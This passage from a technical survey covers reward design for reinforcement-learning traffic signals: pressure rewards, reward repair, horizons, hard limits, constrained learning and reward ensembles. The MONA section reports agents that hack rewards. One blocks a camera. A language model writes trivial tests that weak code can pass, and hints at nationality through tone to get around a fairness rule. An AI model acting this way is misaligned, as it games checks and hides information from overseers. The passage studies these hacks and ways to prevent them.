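Traffic theory can supply a reward that has no weights to tune. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *PressLight*, train a DQN at each junction with the reward

r = −Σ |x(l)/x_max(l) − x(m)/x_max(m)|

For each movement, x(l) is the number of vehicles on the incoming lane, x(m) the number on the outgoing lane, and x_max the number that each lane can hold. The reward is highest when incoming and outgoing lanes are equally full.

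The choice is based on the proof that max-pressure control keeps queues bounded whenever any control could. Wei and colleagues state two theorems that extend this result to their controller when its policy is optimal. The first assumes that the signals can serve the average demand and that vehicles take up no space, so a queue never blocks the junction behind it. The second allows the main road to fill up but assumes that side streets have unlimited room.

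The proof establishes the bound for max-pressure control but not for the learned controller. In the proof, an optimal policy picks the action with the highest long-run value, and dividing by lane capacity does not affect stability, but the proof does not show that the policy with the best total of −|pressure| keeps queues bounded. Max-pressure control serves the phase with the most pressure to release, while the reward penalises whatever imbalance remains. Suppose ten cars stand on an incoming lane and the outgoing lane, of equal capacity, is empty. Once five have crossed and are still on the outgoing lane, the imbalance is zero, and sending another makes the reward worse even though the lane has room. The reward is also the same for two full lanes as for two empty ones.

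A trained network may also be suboptimal, and discounting can favour holding one green for ever. The original guarantee assumes that changing phase takes no time, whereas the *PressLight* experiments include 5 seconds of yellow and all-red. Even a proven bound on queues would not ensure short journeys. At 1,000 vehicles an hour, queues at the invented junction stay bounded with either 15-second or 60-second greens, but drivers wait much longer with 60-second greens.

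The experimental evidence for the reward is better than the theoretical evidence. Wei and colleagues began with an earlier controller whose reward combined several measures. They gave it more information in two steps and then changed only the reward. The table shows average travel time in seconds on a simulated main road with six junctions and heavy traffic.

| Controller | Steady demand | Demand with a peak |
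|---|---|---|
| Mixed reward | 233 | 258 |
| Also observes outgoing lanes | 202 | 281 |
| Also observes where vehicles are on each lane | 200 | 196 |
| Same observations, pressure reward | 160 | 185 |
| Max-pressure control (no learning) | 262 | 226 |

Changing the reward cut travel time by 20% under steady demand and 6% with a peak. The learned controller also beat max-pressure control, so it was not just reproducing that rule. In steady one-way traffic, it matched the best known timetable, with greens of about 25 seconds for the main road and 15 for the side streets. The policy did not flicker, and successive lights turned green about 30 seconds apart, the time a car needs to drive from one to the next. However, the tests were mostly on long main roads, and pressure was among the worst rewards in the Ingolstadt network described earlier.

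### Repairing a reward with human comparisons

Penalties and pressure both require the designer to know what is wrong with the reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues developed a method, preference-based reward repair, for designers who can recognise bad behaviour but cannot write a formula for it. It keeps the original proxy and adds a learned correction:

corrected reward = proxy reward + g(s, a, s′)

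The correction g is a neural network that takes a state, an action and the next state as input. It is not restricted to potential-based terms, so it can change which policy is best.

Each round begins by training a policy on the current reward. The method then pairs runs of this policy with runs of a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers, and someone judges which run in each pair is better. Write R(A) and R(B) for the discounted totals of two runs under the corrected reward. Training adjusts g so that

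P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(R(A)−R(B)))

fits the judgments, and the next round starts with the new reward.

In the motorway merge task, for example, the proxy ranks a run with a blocked slip road above an ordinary run, but the judge prefers the ordinary run. The correction g could raise the reward for ordinary driving or lower it for blocking the slip road. Two extra terms in the training objective favour lowering the reward for blocking. One keeps g near zero on pairs that the proxy already ranks correctly, and the other keeps it near zero on the preferred run when the proxy ranks a pair wrongly. In a small test world, without these terms, the policy copied the reference policy's route and missed better ones.

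The number of comparisons depends on the task. In the merge task, 19 runs of each policy give 19² = 361 pairs per round.

| Task | Comparisons per round | Performance after two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway merge | 361 | Level with learning a reward from scratch, better than the other methods |
| Insulin | 1,521 | Better than every other method |
| Pandemic | 6,241 | Better than every other method |

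In all three tasks, the repaired reward produced policies that beat the reference policy. New networks trained on the repaired rewards from different random starts also came close to the best achievable performance. Across nine repetitions, the advantage over every rival was statistically significant at some point in the insulin and pandemic tasks, but not in the merge task.

A program, rather than people, generated the judgments in these tests from the true objective, with some random errors. A single pandemic round has 6,241 pairs of runs to compare, which would take a person 104 hours at one minute per pair. Each comparison would involve two complete runs of 192 simulated days. The pairs contain only 158 different runs, however, so asking people to rank runs instead might take much less time.

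Performance fell in the small test world when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues made the simulated judge noisier, so that its accuracy on a pair it had judged correctly 90% of the time dropped to 75%. The proxy must also contain some useful information, since the method did not reach near-optimal performance in the same test world when it started from a random reward. However, a randomly initialised reference policy worked about as well as a realistic one, because the reference policy's main purpose is to provide behaviour that differs from the faulty policy's.

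Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that, once the policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy, assuming error-free judgments on every possible pair of runs. The proof does not guarantee the best policy, because the method stops correcting the reward when the proxy agrees with the comparisons collected so far. A traffic signal trained this way might therefore stop flickering between phases and outperform a poor fixed timetable, yet still have green phases of the wrong length.

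### Extending the horizon

If the reward is sound in the long run but the controller is myopic, the designer can keep the reward and extend the horizon, most directly by raising γ. Pan uses γ = 0.8 with five-second decisions, which gives a horizon of 25 seconds. On the invented junction, holding a green for ever would still be optimal at this setting if more than about 1,300 vehicles an hour used the green road. At γ = 0.99, that threshold is close to the 1,800 vehicles an hour that a moving queue can release.

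An average-reward objective has no discount factor. The controller maximises ρ, the average reward over an endless run, and the value of an action is the expected sum of rᵢ − ρ over all later steps. If the reward is minus the queue, a car that waits forever lowers the average but a single phase change does not, so no finite switching penalty can make it optimal to abandon that car. However, temporary harm does not affect the objective, so two policies with the same long-run average are equally good under it, even if one begins with an hour-long jam.

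A longer horizon makes learning noisier. If rewards are independent and have equal variance, the standard deviation of their discounted sum is 1/√(1−γ²) times that of a single reward. This factor is 1.7 at γ = 0.8, 7.1 at 0.99 and 22 at 0.999. Detecting a given difference between two actions by comparing such sums therefore takes about 18 times as many samples at 0.99 as at 0.8. A DQN uses its own estimate of the next state's value instead of summing rewards over a whole run, but errors in that estimate accumulate. A constant error of ε in each update grows to ε/(1−γ), or 100ε at γ = 0.99.

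Longer decisions extend the horizon in seconds without raising γ. Kwesiga, Guin and Hunter found that training was faster and more stable with 3-second decisions than with 1-second decisions. They list a single γ of 0.99, so the longer decisions probably also tripled the horizon, from 100 to 300 seconds. Training therefore became more stable without a shorter horizon. But longer decisions also delay the controller's response. With 10-second decisions, a driver who arrives at a red light at an otherwise empty junction waits an average of 5 seconds before the controller can react.

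### Shortening the horizon on purpose

A longer horizon also lets a controller discover plans that exploit a faulty reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose the opposite remedy for this problem. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains an agent with γ = 0, so it maximises only

immediate reward + approval

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still act with the future in mind, but only in ways the overseer expects to work.

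The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which the high score requires at least two actions. In one experiment, an agent on a grid is meant to push one box into a hole. Each box pushed in earns 1 point, and each step subtracts 0.01. A camera ends the run when it detects a box going in. The agent can block the camera with one box, push the other into the hole and then push in the first as well. This scores higher than pushing in one box if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps.

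Agents with a long horizon learned to block the camera, while agents trained with a one-step horizon and accurate approval pushed in one box, as intended. When Farquhar and colleagues added errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task reliably. Even with large errors, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without hacking.

The other two experiments used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and had two steps each. In the first, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests that a bad program could pass. With MONA, its measured reward was lower, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests. In the second, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning nationality and then decided on the loan from the summary. Ordinary training, but not MONA,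 taught it to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary.

The approval must come from judgment, not from measured results. Farquhar and colleagues tried basing it on what happened when a fixed copy of the model made the loan decision, and the hidden hints returned. The shaping theorem helps explain why. If the approval equals the change in the best long-run proxy reward, an agent that looks one step ahead chooses the same actions as one with a full horizon, and so finds the same hacks.

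MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. The method also rules out good plans that the overseer does not understand. Farquhar and colleagues considered MONA probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and recommended improving monitoring first.

### Choosing between a longer and a shorter horizon

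The best horizon for a traffic signal controller depends on how accurately the reward and simulator represent later consequences. A phase change causes dead time before it brings any benefit, so the horizon needs to extend past the dead time. If the reward measures delay correctly and the simulator is realistic, a longer horizon mostly lets the controller account for real consequences, and the main drawback is slower learning.

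Other delayed effects are faults in the simulator. SUMO, for example, removes stuck vehicles, which can shorten the measured queue. If it removes them after five minutes, a controller with γ = 0.99 and five-second decisions might gain by keeping a lane red until its cars are removed, because a reward five minutes away still has 55% of the weight of an immediate one. This is a multi-step hack, since no single decision achieves it. A controller with a 3-second horizon would gain nothing from this within its horizon, but it might still keep the same lane waiting because of the dead time.

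Applying MONA here would require estimating the value of a phase change without measuring its outcome. Traffic engineers already have such estimates. For example, some max-pressure rules switch phases only when the gain exceeds the lost time. These rules use a one-step lookahead and rely on a person's understanding of what follows. Such estimates may be too crude for heavy traffic, as a fixed switching threshold shows.

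Another option is an intermediate horizon, such as 60 seconds. A reward that follows 7 seconds of dead time then keeps 89% of its weight, while one five minutes away keeps less than 1%. If a designer knows that the simulator removes stuck cars, it is better to turn that feature off or penalise removals and keep the longer horizon. A limited horizon is more useful against faults that nobody has found yet.

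## Tests of hard limits and constrained learning

A designer can restrict what the controller may do, rather than change the reward or the horizon. Signal software can enforce some limits at every moment, whatever phase the policy requests. Other limits depend on how traffic responds, and constrained learning trains the policy to stay within them.

### Limits built into the controller

A signal can have a maximum green time as well as a minimum, so that the controller can't hold one phase too long. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Runtime-Tunable Transit Signal Priority* (2026) describes a controller that requests a phase every 4 seconds. Requests to change have no effect during the first 20 seconds of a green, and no green can last longer than 50 seconds.

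In *VissimRL*, a toolkit for training controllers in the VISSIM traffic simulator, Chang, Huang and colleagues (2026) impose 3 seconds of yellow and 2 seconds of all-red at each signal change, and they limit greens to between 5 and 120 seconds.

Most real signal hardware also limits controllers to plans that repeat the phases in a set order, according to *GuideLight* (Jiang, Xiong et al., 2024). The paper's learned controller keeps that order and, in each cycle, can lengthen or shorten each green by 5 seconds or leave it unchanged. A green needs eight cycles to grow from 20 to 60 seconds, so the timing stays steady but responds slowly to a sudden queue.

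A mask removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses. The network scores every action, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. The mask replaces the scores of forbidden actions with large negative numbers, which makes their probability practically zero. To enforce a minimum green time, the mask allows only the current phase until that time has passed. *Vision-Based Density Estimation for Adaptive Traffic Control* (2026) proposes this mask to limit rapid oscillation.

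*Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* uses masks at a simulated junction with eight permitted pairs of phases. On traffic like that used in training, the learned controller reduced average delay by 11% to 32%, depending on the direction of travel, compared with an optimised vehicle-actuated signal with the same minimum greens.

A controller can also set the length of a green in advance instead of deciding every few seconds whether to end it. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* does this with Alsaqabi's Kuwait controller. *Spatio-temporal dual-stage hypergraph MARL for human-centric multimodal corridor traffic signal control* (2026) lets the controller choose a phase and its length together, from 152 combinations of four phases and 38 lengths (8 to 45 seconds). The controller can't choose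 the same phase twice in a row, so it has to change phase after 45 seconds at most, even if nobody is waiting on the other roads.

### Whether the hardware limits are enough

Cabrejas Egea and colleagues left the frequency of phase changes out of their rewards because signal hardware already limits it. Unlike a penalty, a hard limit holds even if the policy is badly trained. If the simulator includes realistic dead time, a reward based on delay already penalizes wasteful changes, so a separate penalty would count them twice.

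However, a minimum green limits how often a signal can switch but doesn't change how much the controller gains by switching. If switching raises the reward, the best policy may end every green as soon as it is allowed to. At the invented junction with 7 seconds of dead time per change, this policy would serve traffic only 42% of the time with a 5-second minimum and 74% with a 20-second one. Max-pressure control failed in this way with 5-second greens.

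The minimum green time is often set for safety and does not depend on demand. *Adaptive traffic signal control optimization using a novel road partition* (2026) calculates it by dividing the length of the pedestrian crossing by walking speed. A 12-metre crossing and a walking speed of 1.2 metres a second give a minimum of 10 seconds. At the invented junction, 10-second greens can carry 1,059 vehicles an hour, but a demand of 1,500 vehicles an hour needs 35-second greens.

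*A Fusion Approach of Reinforcement Learning and Traffic Engineering*, by Yamamoto and Izawa of a subsidiary of the Japanese company OMRON, tests hard limits directly. It simulates three junctions along a main road, each with its own DQN, using the change in delay as the reward. With a minimum green time of 3 seconds, main-road greens at the busiest junction often lasted only about 3 seconds.

They then set limits based on traffic engineering. They took 60 seconds as the shortest reasonable cycle and 180 as the longest, and divided the green time in proportion to traffic. At the busiest junction, this gave a minimum green time of 19 seconds for the main road and 18 for the side road. The table shows the average delay per vehicle in seconds, including time spent waiting to enter the simulated network.

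| Controller | Usual traffic | Busier main road | Quieter main road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timetable | 115.9 | 224.3 | 97.5 |
| Learned, 3-second minimum | 129.3 | 186.8 | 99.1 |
| Learned, limits based on demand | 94.8 | 141.4 | 77.2 |

The 3-second minimum green was clearly too short. The new limits cut delay by 22% to 27%. Yamamoto and Izawa credit the longer minimums, although they also changed the maximums. The reward was based on delay, and the steadier signals caused less delay, so the very short greens probably came from a short horizon or a learning error.

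Hard limits can also make control worse. When Yamamoto and Izawa forced the outer junctions to keep in step with the central one, without the longer minimums, delay in usual traffic rose to 322.9 seconds because the outer signals held greens for empty roads or cut them to 3 seconds to catch up.

### Legal changes that help nobody

Müller and Sabatelli (2022), in *Safe and Psychologically Pleasant Traffic Signal Control with Reinforcement Learning*, found wasteful behaviour that broke no safety rule. They simulated a junction in Lemgo, Germany, where changing from east–west to north–south traffic requires more than 6 seconds of all-red. Some controllers ended the east–west green, waited through the all-red and then returned the green to the east–west road because more cars had arrived there. This stopped all traffic without letting any north–south traffic through.

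They added rules to the mask to forbid such reversals. They also tested an older design without a mask, in which a separate safety program overrides illegal requests. The table gives averages for the best three of five training runs. The wait figures take the longest wait at each lane or crossing and average these over the junction.

| Controller | Total reward | Longest vehicle wait (s) | Longest pedestrian wait (s) |
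|---|---|---|---|
| Safety program overrides requests | −749.1 | 62.2 | 14.1 |
| Mask with safety rules | −707.1 | 53.3 | 18.7 |
| Mask with safety and comfort rules | −749.6 | 58.4 | 14.8 |

Two of the five controllers with the override got stuck in poor policies, while none of the masked ones did. The masked controllers, which had fewer actions to explore, also learned faster.

The comfort rules lowered the reward by 6%. If the reversals had been mistakes, forbidding them should not have lowered the reward. Müller and Sabatelli suspect the reversals may have been optimal for the reward, which does not include the stress they cause drivers. But the rules may also have blocked useful changes.

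The safety mask did not correct the balance of waiting time between pedestrians and vehicles either. The reward weighted each second of pedestrian waiting a quarter as much as a second of vehicle waiting, and the controllers with the highest reward made pedestrians wait longest.

### Why a maximum red gives only partial protection

With a fixed phase order, a maximum green also limits how long a lane can stay red. If a junction has four phases, a maximum green of 120 seconds and 5 seconds of clearance per change, no lane waits more than 380 seconds for its next green. If the controller can choose phases in any order, it can alternate between two phases and skip the others, so the designer also needs to set a maximum red.

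A limit on red time still allows the controller to give a neglected lane only the minimum green. Suppose the maximum red is 180 seconds and the minimum green is 5 seconds. A policy that gains no reward from serving the lane will give it 5 seconds of green in every 185, enough for about 49 vehicles an hour. If 60 arrive each hour, the queue keeps growing.

A milder version of this occurred in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*. On a traffic pattern unlike any in training, the better of its two learned controllers reduced delay for most directions but slightly increased it for two left turns with 60 vehicles an hour each. The paper attributes this to a reward that minimises total delay. It also notes that when demand is below half of capacity, minimum green times largely determine the timing, and when demand is well above capacity, most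 greens run to their maximum.

### How constrained learning sets a price

Constrained learning keeps the reward and measures a cost separately, such as the number of phase changes. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, state the problem as

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π, J_C(π) is its expected total cost and d is the limit. The usual method trains the policy to maximise J(π) − λJ_C(π), where the multiplier λ is a price for each unit of cost. After each round of training, it adjusts the price:

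λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C − d))

*BAP-SRL* (2026), which trains simulated cars to cross a junction, uses this update. The number α sets how quickly the price moves.

Suppose an engineer wants at most 120 phase changes an hour at the invented junction, and the reward is minus the vehicle-seconds of waiting. The current policy makes 180 changes an hour, λ is 20 vehicle-seconds per change and α is 0.1. The update gives

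λ = 20 + 0.1 × (180 − 120) = 26

Each phase change now lowers the controller's score by 26 instead of 20, so further training favours fewer changes. If the next policy makes 110 changes an hour, λ falls to 25. λ never drops below zero, because a negative value would reward the controller for changing phase.

If training settles with λ above zero, the signal runs at the engineer's limit of 120 changes an hour, and λ is the fixed switching penalty that produces this rate. But the same penalty applies in all traffic conditions. If the simulator leaves out dead time, the right penalty rises steeply with demand, as calculated earlier, so a single λ learned from a whole day's traffic would be wrong for much of the day.

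*Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a partial remedy. The controllers estimate reward and cost separately, so an engineer can change λ after training and measure the reward achieved at each level of cost. The engineer could also set a different λ for rush hour.

If the algorithm discounts costs, the engineer has to express the limit d as a discounted total. With a decision every ten seconds, 120 changes an hour is one change every three decisions. For γ = 0.985, the discounted long-run total is (1/3)/(1 − 0.985) = 22.2, so d has to be 22.2 instead of 120.

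### Limits on average and limits at every step

A limit on expected cost allows some hours to exceed it if others stay below, and the best policy may even depend on this. *Duty-Cycled RSU Sleep Scheduling for Green V2I Corridors* (2026), a paper on saving energy in roadside radio units, cites a classic result by Beutler and Ross that, with a single limit on average cost, the best policy generally chooses at random between two fixed policies. For example, a signal limited to an average of 120 changes an hour could use a policy with 100 changes an hour 60% of the time and one with 150 the rest of the time. It would average exactly 120, but 40% of hours would exceed the limit.

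This may be acceptable for wear, which adds up over months, but it is a poor way to protect a driver on a side road, who gets no benefit from short waits on other days. A mask can enforce a limit at every step if the controller knows in advance which actions would break it. It can guarantee a green within 180 seconds, but a driver may still take longer to cross if the queue ahead is long.

*Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) handles limits of this kind by making the multiplier λ depend on the state. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) uses a similar multiplier for automated driving. Ideally, this multiplier is zero in safe states, positive at the edge of safety and infinite where no policy can keep the limit, so in practice the algorithm has to cap it. At an overloaded junction, no policy could keep the limit in many states, and changing the multiplier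 would not add the missing capacity.

### Why the multiplier can oscillate

The penalty weight λ can oscillate during training. While the signal makes more than 120 changes an hour, every update raises λ, even if the number of changes is already falling. So λ is at its peak when the policy reaches the limit, and the large penalty pushes the number of changes well below 120. Then λ falls while the policy stays under the limit, and the cycle can begin again.

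Stooke and colleagues recognised this as a familiar problem in control engineering. The update adds up past errors, which engineers call integral control, and a badly tuned integral controller overshoots. They therefore calculate λ as a PID controller would, adding terms for the current excess cost and its rate of change. The first term responds to a violation at once, and the second responds before a rising cost has gone far past the limit.

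They demonstrated the problem with a simulated four-legged robot that has to press buttons while avoiding hazards, with a cost limit of 200. Under the ordinary update, cost and λ oscillated throughout training, and cost repeatedly exceeded the limit. The PID version damped the oscillations and greatly reduced the violations. Both versions had the same limit, so the comparison does not show how much the limit itself reduced reward.

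These swings happen between training rounds, but they still matter for a finished controller, because an engineer who stops training at the wrong moment may save a policy that breaks the limit. Some algorithms try to keep every intermediate policy within the limit. Constrained policy optimisation, which *SafeOR-Gym* (2025) includes in its benchmark, attempts this by solving a small optimisation problem at each update. However, Stooke and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which simpler multiplier methods did as well or better.

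### Constrained signals in three cities

In *A Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Traffic Signal Control*, Satheesh and Powell (2025) trained traffic signals in simulated networks based on Hangzhou, Jinan and New York, with 12 to 48 junctions. Each signal chose one of eight phases every ten seconds, subject to three limits. One limited how long a light could stay green, and the other two limited how many consecutive phase changes could skip the same phase or the same light. The cost was the share of lights or phases that violated a limit.

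In tests by its developers, MAPPO-LCE's average reward over the networks and limits was 10% to 13% better than that of three other algorithms, which subtracted a fixed penalty of 0.2 per unit of cost. It also had the fewest violations in nearly every test.

The adjustable multiplier λ may not explain much of this lead. The rival algorithms MAPPO and QTRAN used a learning rate ten times that of MAPPO-LCE. The third rival, IPPO, used the same learning rate as MAPPO-LCE, and its average delay was within 3% of MAPPO-LCE's. Satheesh and Powell also set the cost limit to zero. The cost is a share of lights and can't be negative, so λ could only rise, apart from estimation errors. It started at 0.01 and moved by at most about 0.0001 per update. With one update in each of the roughly 1,400 episodes, it would have ended no higher than 0.15, below the rivals' fixed penalty. λ and that penalty are comparable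 only if the algorithms scale rewards and costs alike.

When all three limits applied together, MAPPO-LCE had fewer violations than IPPO but about 2% lower throughput and 0.6% more delay. These losses are small, but IPPO also received a penalty for violations, so the full effect of the limits on performance is unknown.

The limits on skipped phases and lights were flawed because their counters increase only when the signal changes phase. A signal that holds one green for an hour never violates either limit, even though every other lane is starved. If the signal changes often, the same limits force it to serve phases with little traffic. Satheesh and Powell suspect that this made their controllers switch too often. A limit on how many seconds a lane stays red would have measured starvation directly.

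### Choosing between a limit and a fixed penalty

An engineer can usually judge a limit more easily than a penalty. A limit of 120 changes an hour is clear on its own, but a penalty of 26 vehicle-seconds per change makes sense only alongside the rest of the reward. If someone doubles every reward, a fixed penalty has to double too, whereas the limit stays the same and λ adjusts during training.

The engineer still has to choose the right quantity to limit and the right value for the limit. At the invented junction, 120 evenly spaced changes an hour give 23-second greens and a capacity of 1,380 vehicles an hour. If 1,500 vehicles arrive each hour, the queue grows by 120 an hour even though the signal stays within its limit. To keep up with that demand, the signal could change no more than 86 times an hour. At a demand of 1,700, it could change no more than 28 times, but a cap that low would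 cause needlessly long waits at night.

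## Tests of ensembles, reward uncertainty and trusted reference policies

Penalties and limits help only if the designer knows which behaviour to discourage. A designer who suspects a fault in the reward but cannot find it can instead make the controller more cautious. Some methods combine several judgments of the same behaviour (an ensemble). Others keep the new policy close to one that people already trust.

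### Three designs called ensembles

An ensemble of value estimates is a set of networks that all predict the same discounted reward. An ensemble of reward functions is a set of guesses at the true objective. An ensemble of policies is a set of controllers that vote on each action or take turns. Only the ensemble of reward functions represents uncertainty about the objective. Value estimates and policies usually learn from one shared reward, so if flickering maximises that reward, adding more estimates or policies will not help.

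There are three common ways to turn n scores, X₁ to Xₙ, into one:

average: m = (X₁ + … + Xₙ)/n

minimum: min(X₁, …, Xₙ)

average minus spread: m − k·s

Here s is the standard deviation of the scores, and k sets the degree of caution. The table applies each formula, with k = 1, to three hypothetical rewards for a junction. One reward uses a waiting-time counter that resets when cars creep forward, so it overrates rapid switching. None of the rewards counts pedestrians.

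| Policy | Resetting waiting time | Queue length | Delay | Average | Minimum | Average minus spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady greens | 6 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 6.2 |
| Rapid switching | 15 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 3.0 |
| Steady greens, no pedestrian phase | 9 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 9.2 |

Rapid switching scores higher than steady greens on the average because of one inflated score. Steady greens score higher on the minimum, and also when the spread is subtracted with any k above 0.24. But once the controller can drop the pedestrian phase, doing so scores highest under all three formulas, because the rewards share the same omission and therefore agree.

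The minimum also depends on the scale the designer chooses for each reward. Adding 20 to every queue score would not change which actions score highest on that reward, but the queue score would then never be the minimum.

The point at which the controller takes the minimum also matters. Suppose one reward gives a point for each second of north–south green and another does the same for east–west green. The minimum is zero in every second, so a controller that adds up those minimums gives every policy the same score. If it instead takes the minimum of the two hourly totals, the best policy splits the green time equally.

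### Several value estimates

A Q-network picks the action with the highest estimated value, so it tends to pick actions whose value it has overestimated. Suppose two actions are both worth −100, and each estimate is equally likely to be 10 too high or 10 too low. At least one estimate is too high three times out of four, so the higher estimate averages −95. Training then uses the higher estimate to update the values of earlier states, which spreads the error.

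If the controller has two independent estimates of each action and uses the lower one, the average becomes −101.25. The remaining error is smaller and errs on the side of caution. TD3, the continuous-control algorithm mentioned earlier, uses this idea in its training target:

r + γ min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′))

In *A Structurally Interpretable Hybrid Multi-Head TD3 Framework*, Chergui, Lehis and colleagues (2026) use TD3 to choose both the next phase and the length of its green at a simulated four-arm junction. They report 30% to 60% less delay than under fixed-time, vehicle-actuated and other learned control, as well as fewer phase changes. However, their controller also has minimum greens, explicit limits on oscillation and several policy components, so these results do not show how much the second value estimate contributed.

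*Random Ensemble Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2022) uses a larger ensemble. The learner trains N value estimates and, at each update, takes the minimum of M of them chosen at random. The paper compares different values of N and M, and different numbers of updates per new observation.

Taking the minimum of several value estimates does not always prevent unstable control. Ordinary TD3 controllers use the lower of two estimates, yet they oscillated in the robot tests by Lee, Kwak and colleagues. Overestimation is only one kind of error, and reducing it does not remove the near-ties between actions that can cause jitter.

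### Several policies

A majority vote among policies can filter out random mistakes. If three policies each make a needless phase change at 10% of decisions, independently of one another, the vote makes one at 2.8% of decisions. But if needless changes earn reward, all three policies will tend to make them at the same moments, and the vote won't filter them out.

Chergui and colleagues blend policies instead of counting votes. Several output branches of one network, which they call heads, each propose an action, and the controller computes

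action = w₁π₁(s) + w₂π₂(s) + …

where the weights w depend on the traffic and add up to 1. The controller blends the proposals before it selects a phase, because averaging phase numbers would be meaningless. The average of phases 1 and 3 is phase 2, which may serve neither of the roads that the heads wanted to serve. One head may specialise in clearing queues and another in balancing the approaches. Chergui and colleagues credit this division of labour, on the basis of ablation tests, with more robust control and more consistent learning. This is evidence about learning problems, since the heads share one reward.

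### Agreement among a language model's answers

Some researchers use language models to operate traffic signals because the models can explain each decision in words. Here, "uncertainty" often refers to how much a model's answers vary. Jacob et al. (2026), in *OracleTSC*, fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B to choose signal phases. Fine-tuning is often unstable because most single decisions barely affect congestion, so the reward provides little information about which decisions were good.

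Their method subtracts a fixed threshold from the reward, so that actions with little benefit no longer look worthwhile. It also samples several answers to the same traffic situation and adds a bonus when they agree. A standard measure of disagreement is the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers that choose phase i. If ten answers split evenly between two phases, H is 0.69. If nine of them agree, it is 0.33.

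Greater agreement could reduce flickering caused by near-ties. If the model picks between two phases at random with equal probability, successive choices differ half the time, compared with 18% of the time when the probabilities are 90% and 10%. But the bonus is the same whether the agreed phase is good or bad, so it doesn't account for uncertainty about the objective. Neither does the fixed threshold in *OracleTSC*, which lowers every reward by the same amount and so leaves the ranking of policies unchanged when all runs contain the same number of decisions.

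On a standard set of simulated junctions, the fine-tuned model cut travel time by 75% and queue length by 67% compared with the original model. When Jacob et al. moved it to a junction with a different layout without further training, travel time was 17% lower and queues were 39% shorter. The original model had no traffic training, so much of the gain in the first test may come from fine-tuning in general.

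### Several reward functions

Evidence on ensembles of reward functions comes mainly from language models, with little from control. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a network that predicts which responses people would prefer. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, April 2026) used a small reward model as the proxy and a much larger one as the true objective, and compared an ensemble with two methods that keep the policy near a reference.

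The original language model had a true reward of 15.97. Training with the ensemble raised it to 16.12, while the other two methods reached 16.32 and 16.51. Yet the ensemble had the highest proxy reward, so more of its apparent improvement was illusory. In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues found that this kind of ensemble reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it, because the reward models can share the same errors.

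An ensemble built from published traffic rewards would have the same problem. Few of those rewards count pedestrians, so the members of most such ensembles would agree in giving no penalty for pedestrian delay.

### The written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design, a method Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, treats the reward a designer writes as evidence about the true objective, but only in the situations the designer had in mind when writing it.

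The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in their test environment. The probability that a designer with objective R* writes the reward R is proportional to

exp(β × value under R* of the behaviour that R produces in the test environment)

where a higher β means a more careful designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible objective, given the reward that the designer wrote.

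Suppose a designer writes a reward that counts only queues, after testing it in a simulator with a 20-second minimum green. Before seeing this reward, we think it equally likely that the designer wants only short queues or also wants infrequent signal changes. If the minimum green keeps the signal steady whether or not the reward penalizes changes, a designer with either objective would be equally likely to write the queue reward. Seeing that reward therefore leaves the probability of each objective at 50%.

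Now suppose the simulator had allowed rapid switching and the queue reward had produced it. Let β be 1. A designer who disliked switching would lose 3 points by choosing the queue reward over one with a switching penalty, so would choose the queue reward only 5% of the time. A designer who cared only about queues would lose 1 point by including the penalty, so would choose the queue reward 73% of the time. The probability that the designer dislikes switching falls to about 6%.

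A traffic-signal controller that moves to a junction with a 5-second minimum green should remain uncertain whether rapid switching is acceptable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their agent plan for the worst of the plausible objectives. In their main example, a designer writes a reward for maps of grass and dirt, and the agent then encounters lava. An agent that takes the reward literally may cross the lava, while one that plans for the worst case goes around it.

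The method is limited to objectives that the designer can express with known measurements. If nothing in the system counts phase changes or waiting pedestrians, no plausible objective will include them. Using the method also requires working out how a controller would behave under many alternative rewards, which takes a lot of computation when each reward requires training a network.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

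Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking relative to a reference policy. They require a proxy to have a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy produces. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

This excludes rewards that were never sensible proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. It is also less strict than a definition based on any fall in the true objective, because a policy that gets worse late in training does not count as reward hacking if it still does better than the reference.

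The definition leads to a guarantee. Let p be the policy's gain in proxy reward over the reference, measured in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. The gain in true reward, measured the same way, satisfies

true gain ≥ (p − √(1−r²) × D)/r

D measures how differently the two policies spend their time. For each combination of state and action, take the (discounted) share of time that each policy spends there. Then

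D² = Σ (new share − reference share)²/reference share

This quantity is the χ² divergence. Dividing by the reference share makes it very costly to do often what the reference does rarely.

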